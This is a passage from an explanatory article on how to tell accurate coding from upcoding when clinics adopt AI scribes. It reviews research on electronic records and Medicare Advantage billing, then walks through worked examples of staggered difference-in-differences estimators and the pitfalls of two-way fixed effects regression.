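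A transfer is still a harm to the people who pay it. *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024) used hospital records from five states and estimated that changes in coding since 2011 were associated with $14.6 billion of hospital payments in 2019. Private plans paid $5.8 billion of this, Medicare $4.6 billion and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, $1.8 billion. Taxpayers fund most of the Medicare and Medicaid shares. Private plans recover theirs through premiums, which workers pay partly through payroll deductions and partly through smaller raises. Patients pay directly when they owe a percentage of the bill or haven't met their deductible. In traditional Medicare, a higher visit level raises the patient's share a little, but a higher-paying DRG usually costs them nothing extra because the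 hospital deductible is a fixed sum. Neprash also warns of surprise bills if a scribe's note turns a preventive visit into a visit for a medical problem.

Several gains should be weighed against these costs. If scribes reduce burnout, fewer clinicians quit, which Neprash thinks could lower spending. Clinicians with less typing to do may see more patients, which would raise payers' costs but shorten patients' waits. Doctors may also catch conditions they used to miss and treat them before they become emergencies. Oakes adds that cheaper billing could offset some of the extra payments.

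She says that the treatment and the conversation are the same as before, though Trilliant's claims data can't show whether this is true.

The same tool can therefore be a net cost to payers and a net benefit to society. The net cost to payers is the extra payments minus the savings from any care avoided later. The net cost to society is the cost of the extra time, software and paperwork minus the value of better health and of the time saved. An AI scribe that moved $1 million from payers to a hospital and kept three nurses from quitting could be a loss for payers and a gain for society.

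### Telling accurate records from upcoding

*Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?* (Lin and Joiner, 2025) uses the terms "bill inflation" and "complete coding" for the two explanations of a rise in coded intensity. Both leave the same pattern in claims, so researchers need other evidence to distinguish them, which they can get in several ways.

One test is to check for treatment that ought to follow a diagnosis, as the Blue Cross analysts did with transfusions and anaemia after childbirth. They compared rates across whole groups of hospitals, but it is more informative to measure how many of the patients who got the code only because coding changed had the treatment. Even then, the test misses conditions that deserve recording but need only monitoring.

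Blind chart audits are more direct. Clinical reviewers read a sample of notes without knowing whether AI drafted them, and judge whether each note supports its code. Two reviewers should read each chart, because professional coders disagree over visit levels. But an audit checks the code against the note, not against the visit. If a scribe records a heart exam that the doctor didn't do, the note supports the code and the claim passes.

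Researchers can also measure severity without billing codes, using lab results, vital signs or length of stay, for example. Crespin and colleagues came fairly close to this. For each type of stay, they modelled the chance of a top-severity code from the patient's age, sex, race, insurer, previous illnesses and length of stay, and from the hospital. They fitted the model to 2011 data and applied it to later patients, refitting it in 2016 when the diagnosis codes changed. By 2019, top-severity stays had risen 41%, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents. The model predicted a rise of 13%, to 19.4, which leaves about two thirds of the growth unexplained.

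In Axios' *Hospital billing practices won billions in extra payments, study finds* (2024), the American Hospital Association replied that simpler care had moved out of hospitals. That would make the remaining patients sicker on average, but it wouldn't increase the researchers' measure, the number of very sick patients per 1,000 residents.

The true share due to coding may be higher than the unexplained part, which Crespin and colleagues call an upper bound because patients may have been sicker in ways their data don't show. Their measure of previous illness also comes from diagnosis codes, and it rose by 14% from 2011 to 2015 and by 19% from 2016 to 2019. If hospitals were recording old conditions more thoroughly too, the model counted some of the change in coding as sicker patients. "Upcoding" in their title includes accurate codes that hospitals used to leave out, so it doesn't mean overbilling.

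The example of heart failure shows how much that could matter. Heart failure stays had the largest increase in upcoding, and the share given the code for one specific form of it rose from 2.7% in 2016 to 20.6% in 2019. But *Adoption and Learning Across Hospitals* (Sacarny, 2018) had already found that after a 2008 reform, hospitals could raise their Medicare revenue by over 2% by always specifying the type of heart failure, and that they captured only about half of that. Some of the later growth probably came from hospitals catching up.

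Patients' later health is another check. Suppose 1,000 patients have a major complication on their records and 10% die within three months. The next year, 1,500 have one. If the extra 500 are as sick as the others, the death rate stays at 10%. If only 4% of them die, it falls to 8%, which suggests that the label now covers milder cases. But better treatment also lowers death rates, and a mild complication may still be real.

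Where payment jumps at a threshold, researchers can look for bunching at or just above it. A clinician who bills an established patient by time needs 30 minutes to bill a level 4 visit. Honestly recorded times should vary smoothly, so many visits at 30 or 31 minutes and few at 28 or 29 would suggest that someone chose the number to get the higher payment. People also round, so researchers should compare the bunching at 30 minutes with the bunching at 25 and 35, where payment doesn't change. This test doesn't apply to visits billed by difficulty, and it can't distinguish a doctor who wrote down two extra minutes from one who stayed for them.

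### What electronic records did to billing

The same argument arose when American hospitals replaced paper charts with electronic records in the 2000s and early 2010s. Critics said the software inflated bills by letting doctors copy old text and tick boxes. Economists studied the claim with the methods that researchers now propose for AI, and got conflicting answers.

In *The effects of health information technology on the costs and quality*, Agha (2014) analysed 2.5 million Medicare admissions at about 3,900 hospitals from 1998 to 2005. Hospitals adopted the technology at different dates, so she could compare changes at those that had adopted it with changes at those that hadn't yet. Adoption was associated with a 1.3% rise in billed charges (p = 0.056). Charges are a hospital's list prices, and Medicare's DRG payments mostly don't depend on them, so Medicare's spending may not have risen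 by 1.3%. She found no savings even five years after adoption, and little effect on deaths, drug reactions or readmissions. An earlier version, in *Essays on Health Economics and Technology Adoption* (Agha, 2011), estimates the change in mortality at −0.03 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.30, so the technology could have prevented up to 36 deaths per 10,000 patients without the study detecting it.

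Adler-Milstein and Jha (2014) looked at payments instead. They compared 393 hospitals that adopted electronic records between 2008 and 2010 with 782 similar hospitals that didn't, according to MDedge's *EHR use hasn’t sent Medicare payments soaring*. Medicare's payment per stay grew by $849 at the adopters and by $945 at the others. The difference of −$96 was not statistically significant (p = 0.673). It was no larger among the hospitals most likely to use records to raise their coding, according to the University of Michigan's *Electronic health records don’t increase Medicare fraud, study finds*. The researchers explained that hospitals had already worked hard on their coding before they bought the software.

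Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022), in *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?*, reached the opposite conclusion about one component, the system through which doctors enter orders, estimating that it raised Medicare payments by $1 billion a year. Doctors can fill in a chart from a template, and the Carlson School of Management's *Audit helps curb misuse of hospital patient record systems* gives the example of a tuberculosis template that includes heart disease. If nobody deletes the heart disease, the patient looks sicker in the record and Medicare pays the hospital more. The researchers couldn't tell whether hospitals did this deliberately.

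Their design used a second rollout. Medicare hired auditors to recover wrong payments and paid them a share of what they found. The auditors began in California, Florida and New York in 2005, added three more states in 2007 and covered the whole country from 2010. If order-entry systems simply improved records, the rise in coded severity should also appear where there were audits. It did not in early results from Ganju (2019), *Health Insurance and the Role of Health IT Systems*, which cover Arizona, Florida, Kentucky and Maryland from 2004 to 2013. Adoption raised the share of patients coded at the top severity by 4.2 percentage points (standard error 1.0) where there were no audits, but the estimate was −0.6 points (standard error 0.5) where there were audits. With all the years and states pooled, the estimate was almost zero.

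The same rise could occur if sicker patients chose the better-equipped hospitals. Patients at neighbouring hospitals should then have become less complex, but *Does the Adoption of EMR Systems Inflate Medicare Reimbursements?*, an early draft by Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou, found no such decline. The audit test is less conclusive than it looks because a hospital that fears auditors may also stop billing for real complications. In addition, most of the unaudited data come from Kentucky and Maryland, and Maryland sets its own hospital rates instead of using Medicare's.

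Still, the audits probably explain much of the disagreement. Adler-Milstein and Jha studied hospitals that adopted just before auditors reached the whole country, so a temporary rise would have been easy to miss. Lee and Choi (2021), in *Improved efficiency of coding systems with health information technology*, found that more technology was associated with a lower case-mix index at 309 hospitals from 2009 to 2015. But those hospitals were in California, where the audits began.

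Lin and Joiner analyzed 3.5 million audits from 2009 to 2015. According to UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines*, hospitals with advanced records had 11.7% lower underpayments and no higher overpayments. This is good evidence of complete coding in those years, but it can't rule out inflation in earlier years, because audit results exist only where there were audits. Auditors also looked mostly for overpayments. In the pilot, only 4% of the claims they corrected were underpayments, so the 11.7% comes from a small and unusual group of claims.

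Statistical precision accounts for more of the gap. The 95% confidence interval around Adler-Milstein and Jha's estimate of −$96 per stay, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly −$540 to +$350. Ganju and colleagues' $1 billion, spread over the 10.9 million Medicare stays of 2010, is about $91 per stay, and their draft had put the effect at $34. Adler-Milstein and Jha's study, which found no significant effect, was too imprecise to detect either amount.

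All of this concerns hospital stays. A critic quoted by Healthcare Dive objected at the time that Adler-Milstein and Jha should have examined outpatient and emergency visits, and doctors now use AI scribes most in outpatient visits. The effect probably depends on audits there too. A study of scribes that runs across October 2025, when Cigna began downcoding, should estimate the effect separately before and after that date. Otherwise, a real rise and its reversal may average out to zero.

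### The same patients under two payment rules

Medicare Advantage is an older case with a clearer answer. A private plan's payment rises with its members' diagnoses, while in traditional Medicare diagnoses don't affect what most doctors earn. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimates how much higher the same person's risk score, which Medicare calculates from diagnoses, would be in a private plan than in traditional Medicare.

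Comparing members of the two programmes would fail because healthier people tend to choose private plans. The researchers instead tracked the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county as private plans gained members after 2006. Switching programmes doesn't change the health of the county as a whole, so if the average score rises as people switch, the private plans must be recording more diagnoses. For example, if private plans score people 6% higher and their share of a county grows from 20% to 30%, the county's average rises by about 0.6%.

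"Upcoding: Evidence from Medicare on Squishy Risk Adjustment" found that private plans produced risk scores 6% to 16% higher than traditional Medicare would have for the same people. The gap was widest where the insurer and the doctors belonged to one organisation, probably because those doctors share in the financial gain.

The method can't identify which diagnoses were wrong, and perhaps few were. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to list every condition, so private plans may have the more accurate records. Taxpayers overpay whether or not the diagnoses are correct, because Medicare sets the payment for each diagnosis using traditional Medicare's records, which omit many patients' conditions. A plan that lists every condition correctly is therefore paid more than traditional Medicare would have spent on the same patients. An AI scribe could raise public spending in this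 way even if everything it recorded were accurate.

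## How does a staggered-rollout study estimate an effect?

AI tools are spreading one health system or clinic at a time, as electronic records did. Researchers can use the staggered adoption dates to estimate the tools' effects with difference-in-differences.

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace difference-in-differences to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and describe it as the most common way to estimate causal effects in the social sciences. It caught on later in medicine. Feng, Ganguli and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences for Health Policy and Practice*, searched PubMed, an index of medical research, and found 2 results for the term in 2000 and 841 in 2024. Baker and colleagues advise researchers to break a complicated rollout into simple comparisons, each with two groups and two periods, and average the results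 only at the end.

### Two groups and two periods

Suppose two groups of clinics both receive an average of $100 per visit in period 1. One group starts using an AI scribe at the beginning of period 2, and its average rises to $106. The other group has no scribe, and its average rises to $102. The adopters' $6 rise includes whatever raised everyone's payments, such as better rates from insurers. The other group's rise suggests that this was worth $2, which leaves $4 for the scribe. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the adopters' averages in the two periods and *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the non-adopters',

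effect = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*N*₂ − *N*₁) = ($106 − $100) − ($102 − $100) = $4.

Baker and colleagues use the 2014 expansion of Medicaid to show why both subtractions matter. Some states opened the programme to more adults that year and others refused. The researchers compared death rates in 978 counties in the expanding states with those in 1,222 counties in states that had not expanded by 2019.

| Deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20–64 | 2013 | 2014 | Change |
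|---|---|---|---|
| Counties in states that expanded | 419.2 | 428.5 | +9.3 |
| Counties in states that did not | 474.0 | 483.1 | +9.1 |

In a before-and-after comparison, the expansion would appear to have caused 9.3 extra deaths per 100,000 adults. In a comparison of the two groups in 2014, it would appear to have prevented about 55, but the same gap existed the year before. The difference-in-differences estimate is 0.1 after rounding, which is close to zero.

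These figures count every county equally. When the researchers counted every adult equally, deaths rose by 3.7 in the expanding states and by 6.3 in the others, so the estimated effect was 2.6 fewer deaths. California had 5.4% of the counties in the states that expanded in 2014 but 27.7% of the adults, so it affects the second estimate far more. Both estimates are correct, but the first is for the average county and the second is for the average adult. Baker and colleagues meant them as an illustration, not as their best estimate of Medicaid's effect. A study of scribes also has to choose between the average clinic and the average visit, and an insurer will usually care about the average visit.

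A regression with a constant for every county and every year gives exactly the same 0.1 and −2.6, so researchers went on to use it for staggered rollouts, where it can give wrong estimates.

### What has to be true

The calculation gives the causal effect only if the adopters' average would have changed by as much as the non-adopters' without the tool. This assumption is called parallel trends. With *Y*(0) as the payment a clinic would receive without the tool, and E[… | group] as the average over a group, it is

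E[*Y*₂(0) − *Y*₁(0) | adopters] = E[*Y*₂(0) − *Y*₁(0) | non-adopters].

The right-hand side is the non-adopters' observed change, *N*₂ − *N*₁. Adding it to the adopters' starting point, *A*₁, gives what the adopters would have received in period 2 without the tool, which is $102 in the example. Subtracting that from the $106 they actually received gives the formula above.

Nobody can check the assumption directly, because the left-hand side is a counterfactual. The assumption does allow the two groups to start at different levels. If the adopters had gone from $150 to $156, the estimate would still be $4. A health system can therefore give the scribe to its highest-billing clinics first without biasing the estimate, as long as those clinics' billing wasn't also growing faster than the others'. *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions*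 (2025) describes a case in Hawaii, where the early physician organisations were chosen partly to represent different islands and different levels of quality. This non-random selection is less worrying than choosing the organisations that were improving fastest.

Trends can be parallel in dollars without being parallel in percentages. Suppose spending rises from $100 to $110 among non-adopters and from $200 to $220 among adopters. If adopters' spending would have risen by the same $10 without the tool, the tool's effect is $10. If it would have risen by the same 10%, the effect is zero. Splitting spending into prices, visits and coded intensity requires logarithms, so it relies on trends being parallel in percentages. The researcher has to give a reason for assuming one or the other, such as that insurers raise their rates by a percentage.

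The estimate depends on three more assumptions. The first is that the tool has no effect before the adoption date, which economists call no anticipation. This would fail if, for example, clinics sent their doctors on a documentation course three months before the scribe arrived and the course raised billing. The "before" figure would then be too high and the estimate too low. When researchers know how long the preparation took, they can use a period before it began as the baseline.

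The tool must also have no spillovers, meaning effects on clinics that didn't adopt it. Suppose some doctors work at both kinds of clinic and carry over documentation habits from the scribe, which raises payments at the non-adopting clinics by $1. Those clinics then gain $2 instead of $1, so the study estimates the scribe's effect on adopters at $4 when the true effect is $5. If insurers instead respond to the scribes by cutting everyone's rates, payments at the non-adopting clinics fall below what they would have been, and the study overstates the effect.

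Finally, the method requires clinics to keep using the tool once they adopt it. Some will cancel their subscriptions. A researcher can still count them as adopters from the day they started, but the estimate is then the effect of starting to use the tool, whether or not the clinic kept using it.

### Several adoption dates

Feng and colleagues reviewed 42 difference-in-differences papers from three leading medical journals, and 20 of them studied something that began at different times in different places. A third group of clinics extends our example to this case. The three groups are the same size, and the table shows their average payments per visit.

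| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters (scribe from period 2) | $100 | $106 | $116 |
| Late adopters (scribe from period 3) | $100 | $102 | $108 |
| Never-adopters | $100 | $102 | $104 |

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with multiple time periods*, propose estimating a separate effect for each group in each period after it adopts. A group here means all the units that adopted at the same date. The group-time effect, written ATT(*g*, *t*), is the average effect in period *t* on the units that adopted in period *g*:

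ATT(*g*, *t*) = E[*Y*ₜ(*g*) − *Y*ₜ(0) | *G* = *g*].

*G* is the period in which a unit adopts, *Y*ₜ(*g*) is its outcome in period *t* if it adopts in period *g*, and *Y*ₜ(0) is its outcome if it never adopts. ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", where the treatment is the scribe.

To estimate it, take the group's change since the last period before it adopted, and subtract the comparators' change over the same periods. With the never-adopters as comparators, the example has three group-time effects:

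| | Group's change | Never-adopters' change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters, period 2 | $106 − $100 = $6 | $102 − $100 = $2 | $4 |
| Early adopters, period 3 | $116 − $100 = $16 | $104 − $100 = $4 | $12 |
| Late adopters, period 3 | $108 − $102 = $6 | $104 − $102 = $2 | $4 |

The simple average of the three is $6.67. The late adopters' baseline is period 2, their last period without the scribe. The early adopters' effect tripled in their second period with the scribe, which could happen at a real clinic if more of its doctors began to use it.

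Staggered start dates make it less likely that a coincidence will be mistaken for an effect. If all the adopters had started in period 2, anything else that happened to them then, such as a new contract with an insurer, would look like an effect of the scribe. With two start dates, a similar coincidence would also have to happen to the late adopters in period 3.

These estimates depend on correct adoption dates. Suppose a researcher relies on a press release and dates the late adopters to period 2, one period too soon. The estimated effects for that group are then $0 in period 2 and $4 in period 3, an average of $2 instead of $4. If the researcher dates the early adopters to period 3, one period too late, the baseline becomes $106 and the estimate for period 3 falls from $12 to $8. One solution is to use logs of when each person started using AI, as *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*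 (2026) did for developers at a company that introduced an AI mandate, instead of using the date of the mandate. Scribe vendors hold similar logs for doctors.

### Choosing the comparators

The late adopters can also serve as a comparison group until they adopt. In period 2 they don't have the scribe yet, and their payments rise by $2, the same as the never-adopters'. Comparing the early adopters with both groups still gives an effect of $4, but the estimate is more precise because it uses twice as many comparison clinics. In period 3 the late adopters have the scribe too, so only the never-adopters can serve as the comparison group.

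Without never-adopters, the study would have comparators only in period 2. The researcher could estimate the early adopters' first $4 but not their later $12. As AI scribes spread, a study that starts late may have the same problem.

Callaway and Sant'Anna suggest using never-adopters as the comparison group when there are many of them and they resemble the adopters. In health care, never-adopters often differ from adopters, as small rural hospitals without AI do. Clinics that will buy the same scribe next year are probably a better match, but using them requires assuming that more trends are parallel, including some from before the later groups adopted. Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend choosing between the two groups based on what is known about the units, because choosing with a statistical test distorts the results.

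The standard regression compares clinics that adopt the scribe later with clinics that already have it. The earlier adopters are a poor comparison because the scribe may still be changing their payments.

### Averaging the effects

A study with ten adoption dates and twenty periods can have more than a hundred group-time effects, so researchers average them. They can do this in several ways, each suited to a different question.

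| Average | Result in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| By time since adoption | $4 in the first period of use, $12 in the second | How does the effect change as clinics use the tool for longer? |
| By adoption date | $8 for early adopters, $4 for late adopters | Which adopters saw the larger effect during the study? |
| By calendar period | $4 in period 2, $8 in period 3 | How much did the tool add per visit at the clinics using it at that time? |
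| Overall, counting each group-time effect equally | $6.67 | How much did the tool add to the average visit at a clinic while it had the tool? |
| Overall, counting each adopter equally | $6 | What was the effect on the average adopting clinic? |

The $6 is the average of the early adopters' $8 and the late adopters' $4. Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend it as the single summary figure because the $6.67 counts early adopters twice for having had the tool twice as long. But $6.67 is the right figure for an insurer that wants to know its total bill. If each group has 1,000 visits per period, clinics had the scribe for 3,000 visits, and 3,000 × $6.67 is about $20,000, the sum of the separate effects ($4,000 + $12,000 + $4,000).

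Both groups gained $4 in their first period with the scribe. The early adopters' average gain is higher, at $8 compared with $4, because the study ended before the late adopters had a second period, so the difference doesn't show that the scribe worked better for the early adopters.

Averages by time since adoption can also mislead, because the averages for later periods include fewer groups. Suppose the late adopters' effect had been $10 instead of $4. The average effect would be $7 in the first period of use and still $12 in the second, so it would appear to grow by $5. But the effect in the only group observed in both periods grew by $8, from $4 to $12. Researchers can avoid this problem by including only groups they observe in every period they compare, though this leaves them with less data.

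*Getting Started with the did Package*, a guide to software for this method, compares three ways of averaging the effects in simulated data. The true effect is 1 in a unit's first period of use, 2 in its second and 3 in its third. Averaging all the group-time effects, weighted by group size, gives 1.66. Averaging first by time since adoption, and then across those averages, gives 1.99. Averaging first by adoption date instead gives 1.49. All three are accurate estimates of different quantities, so a paper that reports "the effect" of an AI tool should say which average it used.

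### Reading an event-study chart

An event study plots the averages by time since adoption. The horizontal axis counts periods from each unit's adoption date, so 0 is the period of adoption, 1 is the next period and −1 is the period before. The vertical axis shows how much the adopters' outcome has changed relative to the comparators'. In the clinic example, the chart would have points at $4 for period 0 and $12 for period 1.

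The points to the left of 0 are a check, and they should be close to zero because the tool can't have had an effect yet. The example has one such check, from period 1 to period 2, when payments rose by $2 for both the late adopters and the never-adopters. In many charts the point at −1 is exactly zero because it is the baseline, so only the earlier points serve as a check.

If the points climb steadily before adoption and keep climbing afterwards, the adopters were probably already on a different trend from the comparison clinics. A jump just before adoption could mean that clinics changed their billing while they prepared, or that the adoption dates are wrong. A flat line before adoption followed by a rise is consistent with an effect of the tool but doesn't prove one, because noisy data can easily hide a small difference in trends.

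In the software guide's chart of simulated data, the two estimates before adoption are 0.00 and 0.01, and the three after it are 0.99, 2.02 and 2.96. Each has a band showing its statistical uncertainty. Ordinary 95% intervals are too narrow for judging all the points together. With ten independent points, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The guide therefore uses wider bands that contain all the true values at once with 95% probability. For its group-time effects, the bands extend 2.7 standard errors either side of each estimate instead of the usual 1.96.

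### How many independent observations are there?

The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth by chance, and it is easy to underestimate. Claims data contain millions of visits, but visits at the same health system share contracts and a billing department, and often the system gave all its clinics the scribe at once.

Suppose 10 health systems adopt an AI scribe and 10 don't, and each has 10,000 visits before the rollout and 10,000 after it. Payments for single visits have a standard deviation of $30. Each system's average payment also drifts between the two periods for reasons unrelated to the scribe, with a standard deviation of $2. A researcher who treats all 400,000 visits as independent gets a standard error of $0.19, so an estimated effect of $1 looks almost certain to be real. But the drift affects whole systems, and with only 20 systems the correct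 standard error is about $0.91, so an estimate of $1 could easily be chance. Even with unlimited visits at each system, the standard error would fall only to $0.89.

Researchers correct for this by clustering, which means calculating the standard error in a way that allows for correlation between visits in the same cluster. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues recommend clustering at the level at which units independently receive the treatment (*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, 2022). Abadie, Athey and colleagues similarly argue that the choice depends on how the study sampled its units and how those units came to be treated (*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, 2017). The clusters are therefore health systems if each system decides on adoption for all its clinics, or doctors if each doctor decides individually.

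Only 20 of the 42 papers in Feng and colleagues' review clustered their standard errors at the level of the treatment, and only 6 of those 20 had many clusters or used a method designed for few. The usual formula for clustered standard errors becomes unreliable when there are few adopters or few comparators, however many visits each has, so a study of six health systems would need a method designed for few clusters.

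Economists don't entirely agree that standard errors should be clustered at the level where the treatment was decided. States decided whether to expand Medicaid, but Baker and colleagues clustered by county. With county clustering, their estimate of 2.6 fewer deaths has a standard error of 1.5, which gives a 95% interval from about 5.5 fewer deaths to 0.3 more. They argue that an event specific to one state can be treated as a possible violation of parallel trends instead of as chance, and they acknowledge that this choice is controversial. Their interval therefore doesn't account for the risk that something unrelated to Medicaid affected deaths in the expanding states. A scribe study that clusters by clinic when whole health systems made the decision leaves out the same kind of risk, so its interval will probably be too narrow.

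## Why can the standard regression give the wrong answer?

The $6.67 average in the clinic example came from estimating three effects separately and then averaging them. Until about 2020, most researchers would have run a single regression instead:

*Y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β*D*ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

*Y*ᵢₜ is the payment per visit at clinic *i* in period *t*. The constant αᵢ captures lasting differences between clinics, and λₜ captures anything that changes payments by the same amount at every clinic in a period. *D*ᵢₜ is 1 when the clinic has the scribe and 0 when it doesn't, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. Researchers read the coefficient β as the effect of the scribe. Economists call this a two-way fixed effects regression because it has a constant for each clinic and each period.

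Because β matches the simple two-group estimate, as in the Medicaid example, the regression looked like the natural extension to longer rollouts. It handles any number of adoption dates in one line of code. If the tool has the same effect on every clinic in every period, β is that effect, and the regression usually estimates it more precisely than other methods do. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018) found in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* that 20% of the empirical articles in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2012 used a regression of this kind.

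In the clinic example, the regression gives $4. If the researcher drops the never-adopters, it gives $0, although the scribe raised payments at every clinic that adopted it.

### How the regression gets to zero

Early adopters' payments rose from $100 to $106 to $116, and late adopters' payments rose from $100 to $102 to $108. With only these two groups, the regression averages two comparisons.

The first covers periods 1 and 2, when the early adopters start using the scribe and the late adopters don't have it yet. It gives (106 − 100) − (102 − 100) = $4, which is correct.

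The second covers periods 2 and 3, when the late adopters start. The early adopters have the scribe in both periods, so the regression uses them as the comparison group:

(108 − 102) − (116 − 106) = 6 − 10 = −$4.

The late adopters' $6 consists of $2 that every clinic would have gained anyway and $4 from the scribe. The early adopters' $10 consists of the same $2 and another $8, because the scribe's effect on them grew from $4 to $12. Subtracting the $10 from the $6 removes the $2, as it should, but also the $8, which leaves −$4, and the average of $4 and −$4 is zero.

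Economists call this a "forbidden comparison". It does not bias the estimate when effects are constant. If the scribe's effect on early adopters had stayed at $4, their payments would have risen by only $2 in period 3, and the second comparison would have given the correct $4.

Adding up the two comparisons shows how much each true effect counts towards the result:

β = 1 × (early adopters, period 2) − ½ × (early adopters, period 3) + ½ × (late adopters, period 3) = 4 − 6 + 2 = 0.

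The weights add up to 1, but one is negative, so a larger gain for the early adopters in period 3 lowers the estimate. If they had gained $16 instead of $12, the regression would have given −$2, and a researcher might have concluded that scribes lower payments.

### Goodman-Bacon's decomposition

Goodman-Bacon (2018; journal version 2021) proved in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* that, for any staggered rollout, the regression's estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups. The clinic example has four such comparisons when the never-adopters are included again.

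| Comparison | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Early adopters with never-adopters | $8 | 1/3 |
| Late adopters with never-adopters | $4 | 1/3 |
| Early adopters with late adopters, before the late adopters start | $4 | 1/6 |
| Late adopters with early adopters, after the early adopters have started | −$4 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | $4 | |

The weights depend on the groups' sizes and on how long each group had the scribe. If a group has the scribe for a share *D̄* of the study, its comparison with the never-adopters has a weight proportional to *D̄*(1 − *D̄*), which is largest when the group adopts halfway through. Adding a year of data to the end of a study therefore changes the weights, and can change the estimate even if the scribe's effects stay the same.

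The estimate is $2.67 below the true average. Half of the gap comes from the forbidden comparison. If the last row showed the late adopters' true gain of $4, the weighted average would be $5.33. The other $1.33 comes from the weights, which favor statistical precision and don't match the number of visits or clinics affected.

Goodman-Bacon applied the decomposition to a study by Stevenson and Wolfers of US state laws that let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. The regression estimate of the laws' effect was 3.08 fewer suicides per million women. More than a third of the weight came from comparisons between states that changed their laws at different times, and the effect grew over the years. The average effect after the reforms was closer to 5 fewer suicides per million women.

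### Negative weights

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille derived the weights in another way, which doesn't require any billing data. The first step is to predict *D*, whether a clinic has the scribe, from the clinic and period constants alone. Without never-adopters, the early adopters have the scribe in two thirds of the periods, everyone has it in period 3, and the overall share is one half. The prediction for early adopters in period 3 is therefore 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6. Their actual value is 1, which is 1/6 below the prediction, so the regression uses them as comparators even though they have the scribe.

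The same calculation gives +1/3 for the early adopters in period 2 and +1/6 for the late adopters in period 3. Dividing each of the three figures by their sum, 1/3, gives the weights of 1, −½ and ½. With never-adopters included, the weights are ½, 0 and ½, so the $12 effect does not count toward the estimate.

The standard regression tends to put negative weights on periods when most units are already treated and on the units treated longest. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), which uses overdose deaths as its example, describes the result as too much weight on short-term effects and too little, or negative, weight on long-term ones.

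A few negative weights may not matter much. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille suggest calculating how much the true effects would have to vary for the regression to produce its estimate even if their average were zero. With all three groups in the clinic example, the effects would need a standard deviation of at least $5.66. Their actual standard deviation is $3.77, so the estimate has the right sign. Without never-adopters the threshold is $0, so we can't infer the sign of the average effect from the estimate. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found that 40% of the weights were negative in a 2011 study by Gentzkow and colleagues.

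*Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021), which examines the abolition of primary school fees, suggests dropping the last years of data or keeping only a fixed number of years after each adoption. Either can remove the negative weights. In the clinic example, dropping period 3 correctly estimates the $4 effect in period 2 but leaves out the $12 effect.

### The event-study version

Many researchers replaced the single β with a separate coefficient for each period before and after adoption. In the example, this regression correctly gives $4 for the first period of use and $12 for the second, because both groups gain $4 in their first period with the scribe.

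Sun and Abraham showed in 2021 that it can still fail if the effect differs between adoption groups. In the variation where the late adopters gain $10 instead of $4, the regression gives $7 and $12.60, while the true effects are $7 and $12. It also gives −$2.40 for two periods before adoption, when the true effect is zero. On a chart, the adopters' payments would seem to have been climbing faster than everyone else's before adoption, although all the groups were on the same path until they got the scribe.

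### How the newer methods choose their comparisons

The newer methods never use a clinic that already has the tool for comparison. They differ in which of the remaining clinics they use and in which period or periods before adoption they treat as the baseline.

The $6.67 came from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. Sun and Abraham stay closer to the standard regression, but they estimate separate coefficients for each adoption group and then average those coefficients, weighted by group size. They compare each group with the never-adopters or, if there are none, with the last group to adopt.

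Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, in *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021), use a method called imputation to fill in the missing counterfactual. They fit the clinic and period constants using only observations without the tool, then use those constants to predict what each adopter would have received without it. In the example, payments without the tool start at $100 and rise by $2 per period, so the prediction for early adopters in period 3 is $104. They actually received $116, so the estimated effect is $12.

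In a stacked design, the researcher builds a small dataset for each adoption date, containing the clinics that adopted then and clinics that stay without the tool for a fixed window afterwards. The researcher then estimates the effect with one regression on all the datasets together, with separate constants for each. The regression still determines how much weight each dataset gets, so the result can differ from a simple average.

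| Method | Comparators | Baseline | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | Clinics without the scribe at the time | Last period before adoption | $6.67 |
| Sun and Abraham | Never-adopters, or the last group to adopt | Last period before adoption | $4 in the first period of use, $12 in the second |
| Imputation | All observations without the scribe | All periods before adoption | $6.67 |
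| Stacked, with one period after adoption | Clinics without the scribe for the whole window | Period before adoption | $4 |

The stacked regression correctly estimates the effect in the first period of use at $4. The standard regression also gives $4, but only by coincidence.

The methods can give different estimates on real data, partly because they use different baselines. Suppose a group has eight quarters of data before adoption, and its average payment varies randomly by about $2 from quarter to quarter. Using only the last quarter as the baseline adds about $2 of random error to the estimate, while averaging all eight quarters adds only about $0.71. But if the adopters' payments were also rising by $0.50 a quarter relative to everyone else's, the last-quarter baseline would add $0.50 of bias to the first estimated effect, and the eight-quarter average would add $2.25. Imputation, which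 uses the average, is therefore more precise when trends are parallel and more biased when they steadily diverge.

The methods also handle control variables differently. Imputation usually adjusts for their current values, as the old regression does, while Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend using values from before adoption. A scribe study might control for the number of diagnoses on patients' records to allow for how sick they are. But scribes can add diagnoses, so adjusting for the current number could remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

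### Why the charts look different

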